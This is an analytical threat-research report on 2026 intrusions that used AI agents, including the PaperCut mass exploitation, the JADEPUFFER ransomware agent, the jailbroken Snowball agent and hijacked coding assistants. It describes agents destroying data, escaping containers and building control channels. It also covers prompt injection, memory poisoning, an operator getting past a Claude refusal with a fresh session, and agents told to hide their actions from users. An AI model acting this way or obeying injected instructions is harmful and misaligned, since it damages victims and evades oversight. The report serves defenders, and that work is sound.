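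For the restart, Microsoft gave the application a new registration under ConnectWise's name instead of SkyKick's. This took a couple of extra days because Microsoft wanted to be sure that the applicant was not an impostor. Raissipour said in *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026) that providers had to grant the new application access again in every tenant, at 5 to 10 minutes each, because it starts with no permissions. For a provider with a hundred clients, that comes to between 8 and 17 hours of work.

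ConnectWise accepts Microsoft's attribution. Its chief executive, Manny Rivelo, said the evidence available to the company and Microsoft's analysis pointed to a group aligned with the Chinese state. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegation. ConnectWise says it found no sign of access to its stored backups, and Raissipour said the company had seen no malicious activity in the Cloud Backup environment since 17 October.

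On 11 November, two weeks after the service returned, an intruder used several ConnectWise customers' ScreenConnect consoles to install rogue remote-access software on at least 288 computers at 48 organisations, according to IT Masters Mag's *Ataque a ScreenConnect compromete casi 300 equipos*. Investigators have not linked this attack to the earlier one. ConnectWise's initial assessment was that the intruder had abused another company's add-on.

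The number of tenants in which Storm-0940 planted credentials is still not public and may never be known. ConnectWise published instructions for finding the credentials, but each provider has to check its clients' tenants one by one, including those with a SkyKick connection that nobody uses any more. A credential like the ones Huntress found will work until 2028 if the provider misses it.

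## PaperCut and Nacos: attacks through exposed administration servers

The intruders in the ConnectWise case entered hundreds of organisations with one vendor's credentials. In two other cases, made public between July and September 2026, attackers got in through administration servers that the victims had left open to the internet. One attacker used AI agents to break into hundreds of servers running PaperCut, which manages printing. Another used an agent to attack a single server running Nacos, which stores settings for other programs, and the agent destroyed much of what was on the server.

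### Why these servers matter

Schools, libraries and companies use PaperCut NG and MF to track printing and charge people for it. Administrators usually connect the server to Active Directory so that it can identify who is printing. According to the security company GreyNoise, the server usually belongs to the organisation's Windows domain, and the software runs by default with the highest local privileges. An intruder who can make PaperCut run a command therefore immediately gains full control of a machine inside the Windows network. The server may also hold passwords for the directory and databases, and Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* recommends that victims replace them.

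Nacos, developed by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, helps run large web applications, which often consist of many small programs. It gives each program the locations of the others and the settings to use, which commonly include database addresses and passwords. An attacker with access to these settings can read them to learn how the parts of the application connect, or delete them, which can stop the application from working.

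GreyNoise's *At the Edge* (2026) describes a similar weakness in file transfer products and other software that attackers tried to exploit in early August. Each system held credentials or files for a second environment, so breaking into the system would probably give an attacker access to that environment "without a second exploit".

### From a security notice to a mass attack

On 27 August 2026, PaperCut's developers published a notice about two flaws that together let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. The company confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws and released emergency patches, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*.

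Four days after the notice, an attacker who probably speaks Russian opened an empty workspace and began collecting material on the flaws. The attacker's agents ran on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's scaffolding for programming agents. They compared the unpatched and patched versions of PaperCut, wrote exploits, and tested them in a private lab with its own Active Directory server and eight made-up users. The first break-in at a real victim, in Australia, came just under four hours after the start, and the attacker had domain administrator rights there about two hours and 20 minutes later.

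The main campaign began the next morning. The agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries, and GreyNoise could name 395 of the organisations running them.

GreyNoise attributes the campaign to hundreds of agents. Blackpoint Cyber traced an attack it had stopped to a directory that the attacker had left open to the internet. The files there show that ordinary scripts did the repetitive work, such as checking which servers answered, attacking up to 200 at a time and retrying the failures. The AI handled problems that the scripts could not. It worked out why attacks had failed, changed the code and left notes so that a later session could continue.

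One of these notes listed 291 failed targets by cause. On 60 of them, the exploit had worked but the attempt to create an administrator account had failed. The note split those 60 into machines that had denied the request, machines that could not reach a Windows domain, and machines that did not run Windows. A person would have needed many hours to sort every failed run this way, and without that sorting the attacker would have had to give up on those targets or retry them without knowing what had gone wrong.

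A person stayed involved throughout the campaign. The notes mention material "requested by user" and a scan that the user had interrupted. GreyNoise's timeline shows that the agent asked the attacker for permission to continue on the first afternoon. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation".

### Many footholds, few complete takeovers

The attacker took credentials from 280 of the 440 installations (64%), took operating system or domain secrets from 147 (33%), and gained domain administrator rights through 12 (3%). GreyNoise's table counts installations, so these percentages are shares of the 440 installations rather than of the 395 named organisations.

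An exploit that works on one copy of PaperCut works on most unpatched copies, so each additional victim took the attacker little extra work. Taking over a domain was harder because it depended on how each organisation had set up its network. GreyNoise saw this happen in three ways. Some print servers held the credentials of a more powerful account. Some organisations had not fixed a pair of Active Directory flaws from 2021. Others had installed PaperCut on a domain controller or ran it under a domain administrator's account, so the attacker already had full authority and only had to give it to a new account. In every case, the attacker then copied the directory's database of hashed passwords.

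Where one of these weaknesses existed, the takeover took between five and 144 minutes. A high school in the United States lost control of its domain seven minutes after the first break-in. Ordinary precautions also worked. Cloudflare's web filter stopped at least one attack on a PaperCut server, and security software on some machines blocked the attacker's tools for collecting credentials.

The 3% figure does not mean that the other 97% of networks were well defended, because GreyNoise reports that the attacker left many victims alone for days after breaking in. Of the 78 organisations from the first hour, eight (about 10%) lost control of their domain, compared with between 1% and 2% of the remaining named organisations. The later victims may have had better defences, but it is at least as likely that the attacker had not yet got to them. The total of 12 may be slightly low, since GreyNoise's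 timeline puts the first takeover in Australia but its country table lists none there.

The organisations that kept control of their domains were still at risk, because stolen credentials work until someone changes them. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to pass the access on to others or use it to steal data or deploy ransomware. Twenty-five of the installations belonged to IT providers and print resellers, some of which probably have access to their customers' systems, as ConnectWise did. The attacker's software also looked for vCenter servers, which manage a company's virtual machines, so the attacker evidently meant to use the print servers to reach more powerful administration software.

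### Victims chosen by the software they run

The attacker could find targets without knowing who they were, because services such as Netlas.io scan the internet and record which software responds at each address. A search for PaperCut therefore returns a list of possible targets. The attacker combined results from Netlas with other lists, the largest of which held 4,107 addresses. Scripts then removed servers that did not respond and those the attacker had already finished with. The first full run that Blackpoint Cyber found in the notes had 517 targets.

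Education accounted for 204 of the 440 installations. GreyNoise thinks this probably reflects who buys PaperCut rather than a campaign against schools. In this kind of attack, a school becomes a target as soon as its print server is reachable from the internet, whether or not anyone has a reason to attack it. There is no sign that the attacker profiled individual victims, but the attacker deliberately chose PaperCut and directed the agents against it.

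Some agents have also chosen which software to attack. Unit 42 describes an attacker who gave orders over Telegram to a DeepSeek agent, which then searched an internet-wide catalogue for targets on its own. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) quotes the log of an agent that first targeted Langflow, a tool for building applications on top of language models. The agent found only 84 live servers and estimated that it could probably exploit none of them. It then compared installation counts for ten product families to find a larger group of targets. An organisation could therefore become a target because its software is widely used.

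The PaperCut attacker excluded victims by country. A list from earlier campaigns named 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China, most of the other former Soviet republics, Brazil and South Africa. But GreyNoise's table shows 20 compromised installations in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. One South African victim lost control of its domain. Help Net Security names Russia among the countries hit, but GreyNoise's table lists no victims there.

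GreyNoise calls this "Agents Gone Wild", although it says the cause is uncertain. The agents may have ignored the exclusion list, but a faulty filter is a more ordinary explanation. Blackpoint Cyber found that a script applied the exclusions by looking up each address in a location database. Such databases contain errors, and the attacker kept merging targets from several sources, so some may never have gone through the filter. A later note again excluded Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe from new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 installations, so the attacker or an agent had apparently noticed the problem. The operator's limit failed, but no published evidence shows that an agent decided to override it.

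### JADEPUFFER and the Nacos server

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. Michael Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which named the operator JADEPUFFER.

The agent got in through an internet-facing Langflow server with a flaw that Langflow's developers had fixed more than a year earlier. The agent searched the server for cloud credentials, keys to AI services and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's database and opened a file store that still had its default password. It also set the server to contact the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

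The main target was a separate production server that exposed both a database and Nacos to the internet. The agent logged in to the database as root, but Clark could not determine where the password came from. The agent then attacked Nacos in several ways at once. It tried to exploit a login flaw known since 2021 and to forge an identity token with the default signing key, which has been public since 2020. It also used its database access to add an administrator account directly to Nacos's records, and that account worked.

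The agent encrypted all 1,342 settings in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note. It then deleted entire databases. According to a comment in its code, the data was already backed up on an outside server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

Paying the ransom would probably not have helped, because the agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and never saved it or sent it anywhere. The operator could have recovered the key only from a record of the agent's output, if one existed. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which a model could easily have reproduced from its training data. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have supplied it deliberately.

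"End to end" overstates the agent's independence. Clark later said that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. The Langflow flaw required no login, so those credentials were presumably the database password. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* also concludes that the operator probably already had some information about the target. Sysdig never saw the operator's instructions, so it is not known whether the operator told the agent to attack Nacos or the agent chose to after finding it beside the database.

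Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thinks the operator was an amateur. Walton points out that the operator let the agent encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key. An experienced extortionist would be unlikely to do that, because victims have little reason to pay if nobody can restore their data.

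Clark advises organisations to replace Nacos's default signing key, and this victim had apparently done so. The agent gave up on forging a token when the server's reply indicated a custom key. But the new key did not stop the attack, because anyone with root access to the database can create a Nacos administrator account without it. Keeping the database off the internet would have blocked the route the agent used.

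### Telling a model from a script

Clark's best evidence that a model was involved is how the agent recovered when it could not log in with its new Nacos account. Automation alone does not show this, because criminals have used automated attacks for decades.

The agent created the account at 19:34:24 UTC, and its first login failed 12 seconds later. The program it had used to scramble the password had probably returned nothing, leaving the password field blank. After another 12 seconds, the agent tested two possible causes at once, trying Nacos's default login and preparing a simpler password. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, at 19:35:07, it deleted the account and recreated it, scrambling the password by a different method, and the next login succeeded.

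A script can retry in much less than 31 seconds and can include a fallback method, but its author would have had to anticipate this particular fault. Clark argues that a person would need much longer than the agent did to find the cause and write 15 lines of corrected code. I find that convincing for someone working without help, though a person with a chatbot and some luck might do it that fast once.

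However, the agent made similar corrections repeatedly during an attack that used more than 600 separate pieces of code. When the file store replied in an unexpected format, the agent's next request handled that format. When a link between two databases prevented a deletion, the agent switched off the check that enforced the link and tried again. Each correction fitted the fault, and this pattern is stronger evidence than the 31 seconds alone.

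Clark's other evidence is harder to assess. The code was full of comments explaining what each step was for and why some databases were worth deleting first. These comments suggest that a model wrote the code, but a person could have run it. Clark also reports that the agent responded to text planted on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This could be the best evidence, since an ordinary script would ignore such text, but Clark does not say what the text was or what the agent did.

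The operator came back to the same Langflow server in July with ransomware built to encrypt AI models and training data. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the new program protects its encryption key so that the operator can recover it, which corrects the earlier mistake. When the server failed to download the program, the agent wrote and revised scripts for about five and a half minutes to get out of its enclosed environment and onto the underlying machine. It did this through Docker, the software that manages such environments. Access to Docker's controls amounts to root privileges. ZeroFox takes the return as a sign that the operator had kept or regained access to the victim. But the planted text suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy, in which case Sysdig may have left it open.

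Sysdig faced the same question about models and scripts in an earlier case. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) describes an attack on 10 May that began at an internet-facing server running marimo, a tool for interactive programming. The attacker found cloud credentials there and used them to retrieve a private login key from AWS Secrets Manager, a service that stores passwords and keys for other systems. The key gave access to a gateway server, from which the agent copied an internal database in less than two minutes.

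In this case, Clark relies mainly on the form of the commands. The agent put separators between results and limited their length, which helps a language model read them but is unnecessary for a person at a screen. It also took a password from one result and used it in a later command. One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do". A script's author could have produced any one of these features, but is less likely to have produced all of them.

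Clark also argues, less convincingly, that the agent guessed the names of the database's tables from general knowledge. The agent had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before it copied the first one, so it may have read the names there.

Clark also states that the attack took less than an hour, although the published timestamps cover about 69 minutes. Sysdig recorded no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the attacker's session on the marimo server and the first use of the stolen cloud credentials. That was enough time for a person to look through the credentials and decide what to do next. The evidence that an AI model was involved is strongest in the last 113 seconds, when the agent was working on the gateway server.

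## Campaigns in which the agent built its own control channel

In the PaperCut and Nacos attacks, administration servers were the way in or the target. Once inside, an intruder can also use such software for command and control. Three campaigns that researchers made public between July and November 2026 are evidence that AI agents are not especially likely to do this, even though an agent can learn an unfamiliar console quickly and the console already reaches the victim's machines. In one, an agent inside a telecom company wrote its own tool for carrying traffic through the network. In another, an agent built and ran a control server on its operator's orders. In the third, a person used a programming agent to build a toolkit around an RMM product that the attacker supplies, and the toolkit can uninstall the victim's own RMM software.

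### A replacement for a blocked tool

Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malware, found the attack it calls Operation Snowball during a routine search for directories left open to the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, one directory held more than 70 transcripts of an agent's sessions, along with reports the agent had written. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model whose safeguards the operator had disabled. It spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations whose systems the provider hosted.

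The agent got in through a flaw in Cisco BroadWorks, which runs business telephone services. Cisco had fixed the flaw in August. Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* reports that CISA added it to its list of flaws under active attack on 10 November, two days after Malbear published its findings. The listing is consistent with Malbear's account, but CISA may have relied on that account. Much older flaws in two other programs gave the agent a second foothold and root privileges on a machine connected to several internal networks.

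An intruder can use a machine like that to reach computers that are closed to the internet, usually with a tunnelling tool, which carries one network's traffic inside another connection. When the provider's defences blocked the agent's tunnelling tool, the agent wrote a replacement.

The agent probably decided on its own to build the control channel. The operator sent the agent short messages in Chinese, some only to tell it to continue. In others, the operator set the range of addresses to attack, put three internal machines off limits or asked about the agent's list of vulnerabilities. But the agent also had about 400 lines of standing instructions, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, a Romanian news report. These included orders to steal passwords and look for vulnerabilities, and may have covered tunnels too. Malbear's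 founder, Anna Pham, said the agent had not gone rogue and had done what its operator set it up to do.

The instructions set up the attack as a game. The agent awarded itself up to 50 points for reaching a server and 2,000 for getting into a security platform, and it had 3,725 points when Pham found it. Getting into one security platform earned at least as many points as reaching 40 servers, which gave the agent a strong incentive to look for powerful central systems.

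It is uncertain how close the agent came to controlling one. Malbear says the transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's Active Directory data. Other claims rest only on the agent's own reports, which listed subscribers' billing records, what Malbear describes as millions of patient records in a database that still had its default password, and about 80 backups of Zabbix, the provider's monitoring system. The backups covered customers whose systems the provider manages.

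Infosecurity Magazine points out that Malbear's post does not say whether anyone checked these claims with a victim, how much data left the network or whether the agent broke into all 13 organisations. Știrile ProTV nevertheless presents the access to patient records as fact. The Snowball agent recorded its own successes, and such records are weak evidence. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, Claude reported credentials that did not work.

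Even if the agent reached the backups, that would not have given it control of the monitoring system. A live Zabbix server can be set up to run commands on the machines it monitors, but a backup is only a stored copy. An intruder could probably learn from it which machines exist, and might find credentials for them. Infosecurity Magazine mentions no attempt to log in to a live server, and does not say whether the agent found the backups before or after it wrote its tunnelling tool. The case would be stronger evidence against the idea if the agent had built its own channel despite being logged in to a working console.

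### What the operator ordered and what the agent suggested

*Six Minutes to Compromise*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, to run a botnet, which is a group of infected computers under one person's control. The botnet consisted of eight computers at a dental clinic. Trend Micro analysed 200 logs of the agent's sessions from 19 March to 21 April 2026.

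The criminal already controlled the clinic's computers through an older server. Firewalls and antivirus programs had begun to block connections to it, so the criminal decided to move to a new system. On 23 March, at the criminal's request, the agent summarised the old system in a two-page guide. The criminal then told the agent to study the migration, and the agent prepared the server program, started it on a rented machine and connected it to the internet. Each infected computer then contacted the new server every five seconds, picked up any waiting command and sent back the result.

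After that, the criminal ran the botnet by typing requests in Russian, such as which machines were online or what files were on the dentist's computer. The agent turned each request into commands and reported the results.

The criminal ordered the move to another custom server and chose which of the clinic's machines to search. The agent did most of the design and all of the programming. Trend Micro counted 59 unprompted suggestions or enhancements by the agent during the migration session. The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026) repeats that number without mentioning that it covers only that session.

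Trend Micro does not list the 59. Its report mentions elsewhere that the agent suggested using an idle infected computer and told the criminal to shut down the old server because the two servers were splitting the traffic. Programming agents make suggestions like the second in ordinary projects. The report does not indicate that the agent proposed having a custom channel, or that it considered whatever remote-support software the clinic used.

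The agent looks faster and more independent in Trend Micro's figures than in the company's timeline. The six minutes in the title are the time from the criminal's instruction, at 12:42 UTC, until the new server was working. When the criminal came back from a break at 14:20, none of the infected computers had connected to the new server. The agent identified the cause at 15:12, and all of the computers had reconnected by 15:22, two hours and 40 minutes after the instruction. Trend Micro's figure of ten minutes for this second round of debugging covers only the time after the agent had found the cause.

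The criminal's messages made up 11% of the text in the logs, which the company describes as doing just 11% of the work. A one-line order to move the botnet adds almost nothing to that share, although the migration would not have happened without it.

In one session, the agent refused the criminal's request to build a program that would spread through a network by itself. Trend Micro found that when the agent kept refusing requests like this, the criminal moved on to other tasks.

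### Management software in a person's design

*Gryxa*, by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a campaign from August 2026 in which the attacker controlled computers through administration software installed for the purpose, not the victims' own. The toolkit, also called Gryxa, installs a legitimate remote monitoring and management (RMM) client on a victim's computer and keeps it running. It also steals passwords saved in web browsers and looks for cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker's console listed 324 computers, 69 of them online, but ReliaQuest cautions that not every entry is necessarily a victim.

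The attacker used AI for programming. The code was kept in a public repository, where a commercial AI coding agent is listed as co-author of most of the changes. It also contains 35 write-ups of failed installations, and later changes fix the problems they describe. ReliaQuest writes that AI helped to "build and execute" the operation, but nearly all its evidence is about building. On a victim's computer, Gryxa runs prepared scripts, and no language model chooses the next step. When the scripts find a wallet, the attacker's notes suggest that a person connects through the remote session to access it.

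A person probably also chose to rely on RMM software. ReliaQuest did not recover the attacker's instructions to the coding agent, so the agent could have suggested it. But criminals routinely abused RMM products before they had agents, and this attacker had little need for the suggestion. Either way, the idea was part of the toolkit's general design, so it cannot have come from an agent finding a useful console while exploring a victim's network.

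Gryxa's code can stop and uninstall remote tools that are already on the computer, including any RMM client that the attacker did not install. ReliaQuest thinks the attacker may have been competing with other criminals or trying to keep legitimate administrators out. Either way, an IT department could lose the remote access it needs to clean the computer. ReliaQuest advises against installing a new remote tool before the computer is clean.

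Removing the visible RMM client does not end the intrusion. In the case ReliaQuest investigated, defenders removed the client, and the toolkit returned within seven days. Meanwhile, a component they had missed sent the attacker Windows logs that could reveal which tools and accounts the defenders had used. Gryxa can also disable a computer's security software within about 10 to 13 minutes of losing contact with the attacker's server. ReliaQuest recommends blocking the attacker's servers at the network edge, then removing every component in one pass with the security software's uninstall protection switched on.

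### Why attackers build or bring a channel

Building a custom control channel now takes very little effort. Trend Micro estimates that an experienced developer could write the dental-clinic botnet's code within a day and an AI within minutes. The basic design, a server that stores orders and a client that fetches them, is close to ordinary web programming, which models have seen a great deal of in training. Cisco Talos lists writing malicious software among the main ways attackers use AI. In an account of two campaigns that used agents, Trend Micro analysed AI-written backdoors, which are programs that give an intruder a way back in. Claude also wrote the attacker's control framework in the Mexican campaign.

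This weakens one reason for living off the land, which is that it saves development work. The other reasons remain, since a home-made server brings no privileges on the victim's machines and its traffic has no legitimate purpose to disguise it. Attackers and agents also won't necessarily prefer to write their own server just because it takes little work. Gryxa's developer had an AI programmer available and still built on a finished RMM product. The Snowball agent wrote its tunnelling tool only after the one it was using stopped working.

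The operator's orders are enough to explain why the agent built a control channel in the dental-clinic case. The criminal already had a custom channel and asked for a better one. OpenAI has similarly reported that operators pushed its models over several sessions toward basic command-and-control prototypes. Because the operators requested these tools, the cases don't show what a model would have done if told only to keep access to a network. Snowball comes closer to that situation, because its operator mostly set targets and left the methods to the agent.

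Another possibility is that the victims had no suitable software. That seems unlikely at the telecom provider, which monitored its customers' systems. Trend Micro doesn't say what the dental clinic used. An Acronis count reported by Help Net Security shows that remote tools are common on computers that an IT provider looks after. But every computer in that count already had at least one management product, so the count doesn't cover small businesses that have none.

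Lack of access to the administration software is a more convincing explanation than absence of the software. An RMM client cannot control other clients, so an intruder who controls one computer still needs a login for the console, which may belong to another company and require a second factor. Access to eight computers at a dental clinic would not normally provide that login. A custom channel needs only the ability to run a program on each computer, which the criminal already had.

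Access can't be the whole explanation, however, because the agents inside Hugging Face had administrator rights over parts of its infrastructure and still sent their orders through public web services. An attacker has a good reason to keep its control channel separate from the victim's administration software, since the victim can shut down its own console or change the passwords as soon as it notices the intrusion. The attacker can replace a separate channel without the victim's cooperation. The dental-clinic criminal kept the whole control system in three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes, from which an agent could set it up again on another server within minutes. Trend Micro concludes that taking down such a server still works but achieves much less than it used to.

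This would explain why agents use a victim's administration software to gain privileges and reach more machines, but receive their orders another way. This is not a rule, since the ConnectWise attackers kept their access by adding credentials to management applications that the victims already trusted.

The published cases may also be unrepresentative, because many of them come from attackers who failed to protect their own files. Malbear found Snowball in an open directory, and ReliaQuest could read Gryxa's code in a public repository. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a working environment that the dental-clinic criminal had left exposed. The DeepSeek agent that took orders over Telegram exposed its attacker's whole operation by misconfiguring a file server, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable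 servers* (2026). None of that agent's own attacks succeeded, but the attacker also tried more than 460 systems by hand and got into three.

More careful attackers might use their victims' consoles more often, and researchers would be less likely to find out. A folder of home-made attack tools is easy to recognise as malicious, but an attacker who works through a victim's console leaves most of the evidence in the victim's logs, where it looks like an administrator's work. Custom channels are therefore probably overrepresented in published research, though it is impossible to tell from these cases by how much. An agent's transcripts also record its attempts on a victim's administration software, which is how investigators learned about the login page in Monterrey.

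## AI assistants as administration software on the target

The attackers in the dental-clinic and telecom cases supplied their own AI agents. Other intruders may find one already on the victim's computer, because many employees, especially programmers, have installed AI assistants that run commands, open files and use stored credentials. An intruder who controls such an assistant can do anything it has permission to do. Investigators have confirmed simple forms of this misuse in real intrusions, and researchers have demonstrated more advanced forms in the laboratory.

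### What an installed assistant can control

Programming assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex run on a programmer's machine, where they can install programs, change settings and restart servers. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes two Anthropic assistants that engineers at Elastic use, Claude Code and Cowork. Both can connect to internal systems. Cowork can also work in Slack, GitHub, Google Calendar and the task tracker Jira through connectors, which link a model to other services.

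Staff use these assistants to configure and operate computers, so the assistants serve as administration software, though few companies would list them as such. An assistant can usually access fewer systems than an RMM server because it has only one employee's privileges. But if that employee is an engineer who maintains a Kubernetes cluster, those privileges may include access to the cluster.

An intruder's odd-looking action may also pass for ordinary work on a computer where a programmer uses an AI assistant. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) reports that the security company Sophos examined a week of alarms from Windows computers in June 2026 and found that programming assistants were setting off rules meant to catch human intruders. Access to stored passwords and keys made up 56.2% of the assistants' activity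 that Sophos blocked. In one case, Codex tried to download a genuine Python installer with a Windows utility, then tried another utility when the security software blocked the first attempt. A week of one company's data can't show how often assistants set off such rules.

### A hijacked assistant compared with an attacker's own agent

Claude Code can be either the attacker's own agent or an assistant already installed on the target. In June 2026, a suspected ransomware operator used it as their own agent in intrusions into six organisations, according to Gambit Security's research in Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026). It identified domain controllers and backup servers as useful targets and ranked one victim's databases by importance. At an Australian energy utility, it uploaded an altered configuration to a firewall, which then became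 unreachable.

An agent like this starts with no rights in the victim's network, so the operator has to supply stolen credentials or have the agent find some. But the operator chooses the model and can start again if it refuses. Claude refused in one of these intrusions, and the operator got it to comply in a new session.

A hijacked assistant starts with the access the employee gave it and acts under the employee's name. The employer normally pays for it. The attacker has to accept the assistant's existing model and safeguards. The employer may also have a log of the assistant's work, whereas the attacker or an AI provider usually holds the records of an attacker's own agent.

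One way to hijack an assistant remotely is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the assistant will read. According to Express Computer's *2026 Crowdstrike global threat report* (2026), CrowdStrike found that attackers had fed malicious prompts to legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. This is the largest published count, but it covers several kinds of AI tool and does not separately count assistants that could run commands.

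Attackers can also reach an assistant through material it trusts. IT-Online's *Critical Claude code flaws exposed* (2026) describes flaws that Check Point found in Claude Code. A programmer who opened a malicious project could unknowingly run an attacker's commands and have the key to their Anthropic account stolen. Cisco demonstrated an attack on Claude Code's memory, the notes it keeps for later sessions. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler explains that one poisoned note could influence later sessions, other users and other agents. Cisco had disclosed the method and the flaw had been fixed by the time the article appeared. Malicious add-ons are another risk because they can use permissions the assistant already has. Help Net Security reported that Acronis found more than 575 of them for OpenClaw, an assistant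 that people run on their own computers.

### Commands through desktop applications

Elastic's late-2026 report confirms that attackers have issued commands through AI applications on victims' computers. Help Net Security describes two cases. In one, an attacker connected remotely to a Windows computer and used Claude Code's extension for a code editor to prepare tools and reach an outside server over a concealed connection. In the other, commands run through the ChatGPT desktop application on a Mac read an internal document about the organisation's infrastructure and then accessed the user's saved passwords.

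The document may have been as useful as the passwords, because an intruder could learn from it which systems the organisation runs, without any targeted profiling. The published accounts don't establish whether the attacker asked for that document or gave the application a general goal and let it choose. The case is good evidence that attackers use these applications to run commands, but not that the AI found anything on its own.

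In both cases the attacker misused the AI application after gaining access. Neither case is evidence of a flaw in the applications or a break-in at Anthropic or OpenAI. Elastic's counts of cases involving password-stealing malware and remote IT software do not measure the misuse of AI applications.

An attacker with a remote connection can already run commands, but an AI assistant saves work and disguises the attacker's activity. Mike Nichols, who manages Elastic's security business, said that when an attacker controls an agent, its activity "looks exactly like the employee who installed it". DQ Channels points out that security teams may get more alerts than they can handle if they block every unusual action, but may miss an attack if they trust approved tools by default.

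### Darktrace's laboratory test

The attacker in Elastic's Windows case reached the computer through a separate remote connection. The security company Darktrace tested whether the assistant itself could serve as the control channel and published the result on 12 November 2026 in *Living off the AI*.

The attack requires an intruder to have already compromised a developer's machine and obtained the developer's Claude credentials. In Darktrace's scenario, the credentials were stored on that machine, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*.

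The test ran on a simulated company network with Active Directory. An operator sent Claude Code nine jobs in plain English. The assistant mapped the local network and found employees' names and a password on a file server that required no login. It then identified the account the password belonged to and used that account to look through shared folders. It also downloaded a 1-gigabyte file and uploaded it to Anthropic's file storage. The jobs, the results and the stolen file all went through the Anthropic service that the assistant contacts in ordinary use.

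Darktrace had not seen this technique in real attacks and had tested only Anthropic's platform. The technique did not depend on a flaw in it, so Anthropic had nothing to patch. A more limited type of login would not have given access to the feature that carried the instructions.

Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, said the second half of the attack involved "no refusal, no malicious software and no strange destination". That half began only after the takeover, for which the researchers had run a small program of their own on the machine. A defender could have caught the intrusion at that point. Darktrace recommends software that looks for unusual behaviour as a defence, and it sells such software.

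The test provides little evidence about what an assistant would find without guidance, because the operator read the results and wrote the next job, and the researchers had built the network with a working password on an open server. But the operator could state an aim and let the model choose the commands, whereas an ordinary remote-access client has to be given each command.

Unlike an attacker's own server, this channel depends on a stolen key that the victim can cancel and an account that Anthropic can close. That may help explain why someone who had tampered with the assistant's own software still chose an ordinary backdoor. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), a malicious version of the Claude Code extension was available to users of the code editor Cursor for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 and affected at most 5,000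 of them. The extension opened a connection to the attacker's server that did not rely on the assistant and continued after the programmer closed the editor. It also reported which machines appeared to hold cloud credentials.

### The entry in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks that involve AI systems. Its *AI Agent* entry covers attackers who use an agent already on the victim's system for command and control. MITRE considers such agents capable control channels because they can often run commands, reach the internet and work with other services. According to the entry, an attacker may redirect the agent by prompt injection and keep control by changing its settings or poisoning the information it uses. The attacker may also tell the agent not to report its actions to the user.

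ATLAS grades techniques by the evidence for them. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists this technique as "demonstrated", meaning that researchers have made it work, rather than "realized", meaning that it has been used in real attacks. In one demonstration in February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used instructions hidden in a web page to take control of OpenClaw, according to PromptRiskDB.

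Two related techniques have the higher grade. In the first, an attacker deploys an agent, which PromptRiskDB describes as a partial loss of control for the attacker because the agent makes some decisions itself. In the second, an attacker hides commands in the normal traffic of an AI service. PromptRiskDB's source for this is Microsoft's November 2025 report on SesameOp, a backdoor that used an OpenAI API for command and control. Attackers had therefore already used an AI provider's service as a channel a year before Darktrace's test, which added a legitimate assistant at the victim's end.

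Elastic's two cases do not clearly justify a higher grade for the entry on hijacked agents. Both involve real attackers and installed assistants, but the attacker in the Windows case had a separate remote connection, and the published account of the Mac case does not identify the control channel.

### Models that run on the device

Claude Code and ChatGPT send their text to a provider, which can notice abuse and cut off the account, but no provider can do this for a model that runs entirely on the victim's computer. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) argued that intruders would use these local models to live off the land. An intruder could have the victim's own model write malicious code on the spot instead of bringing it in or requesting it from an outside service.

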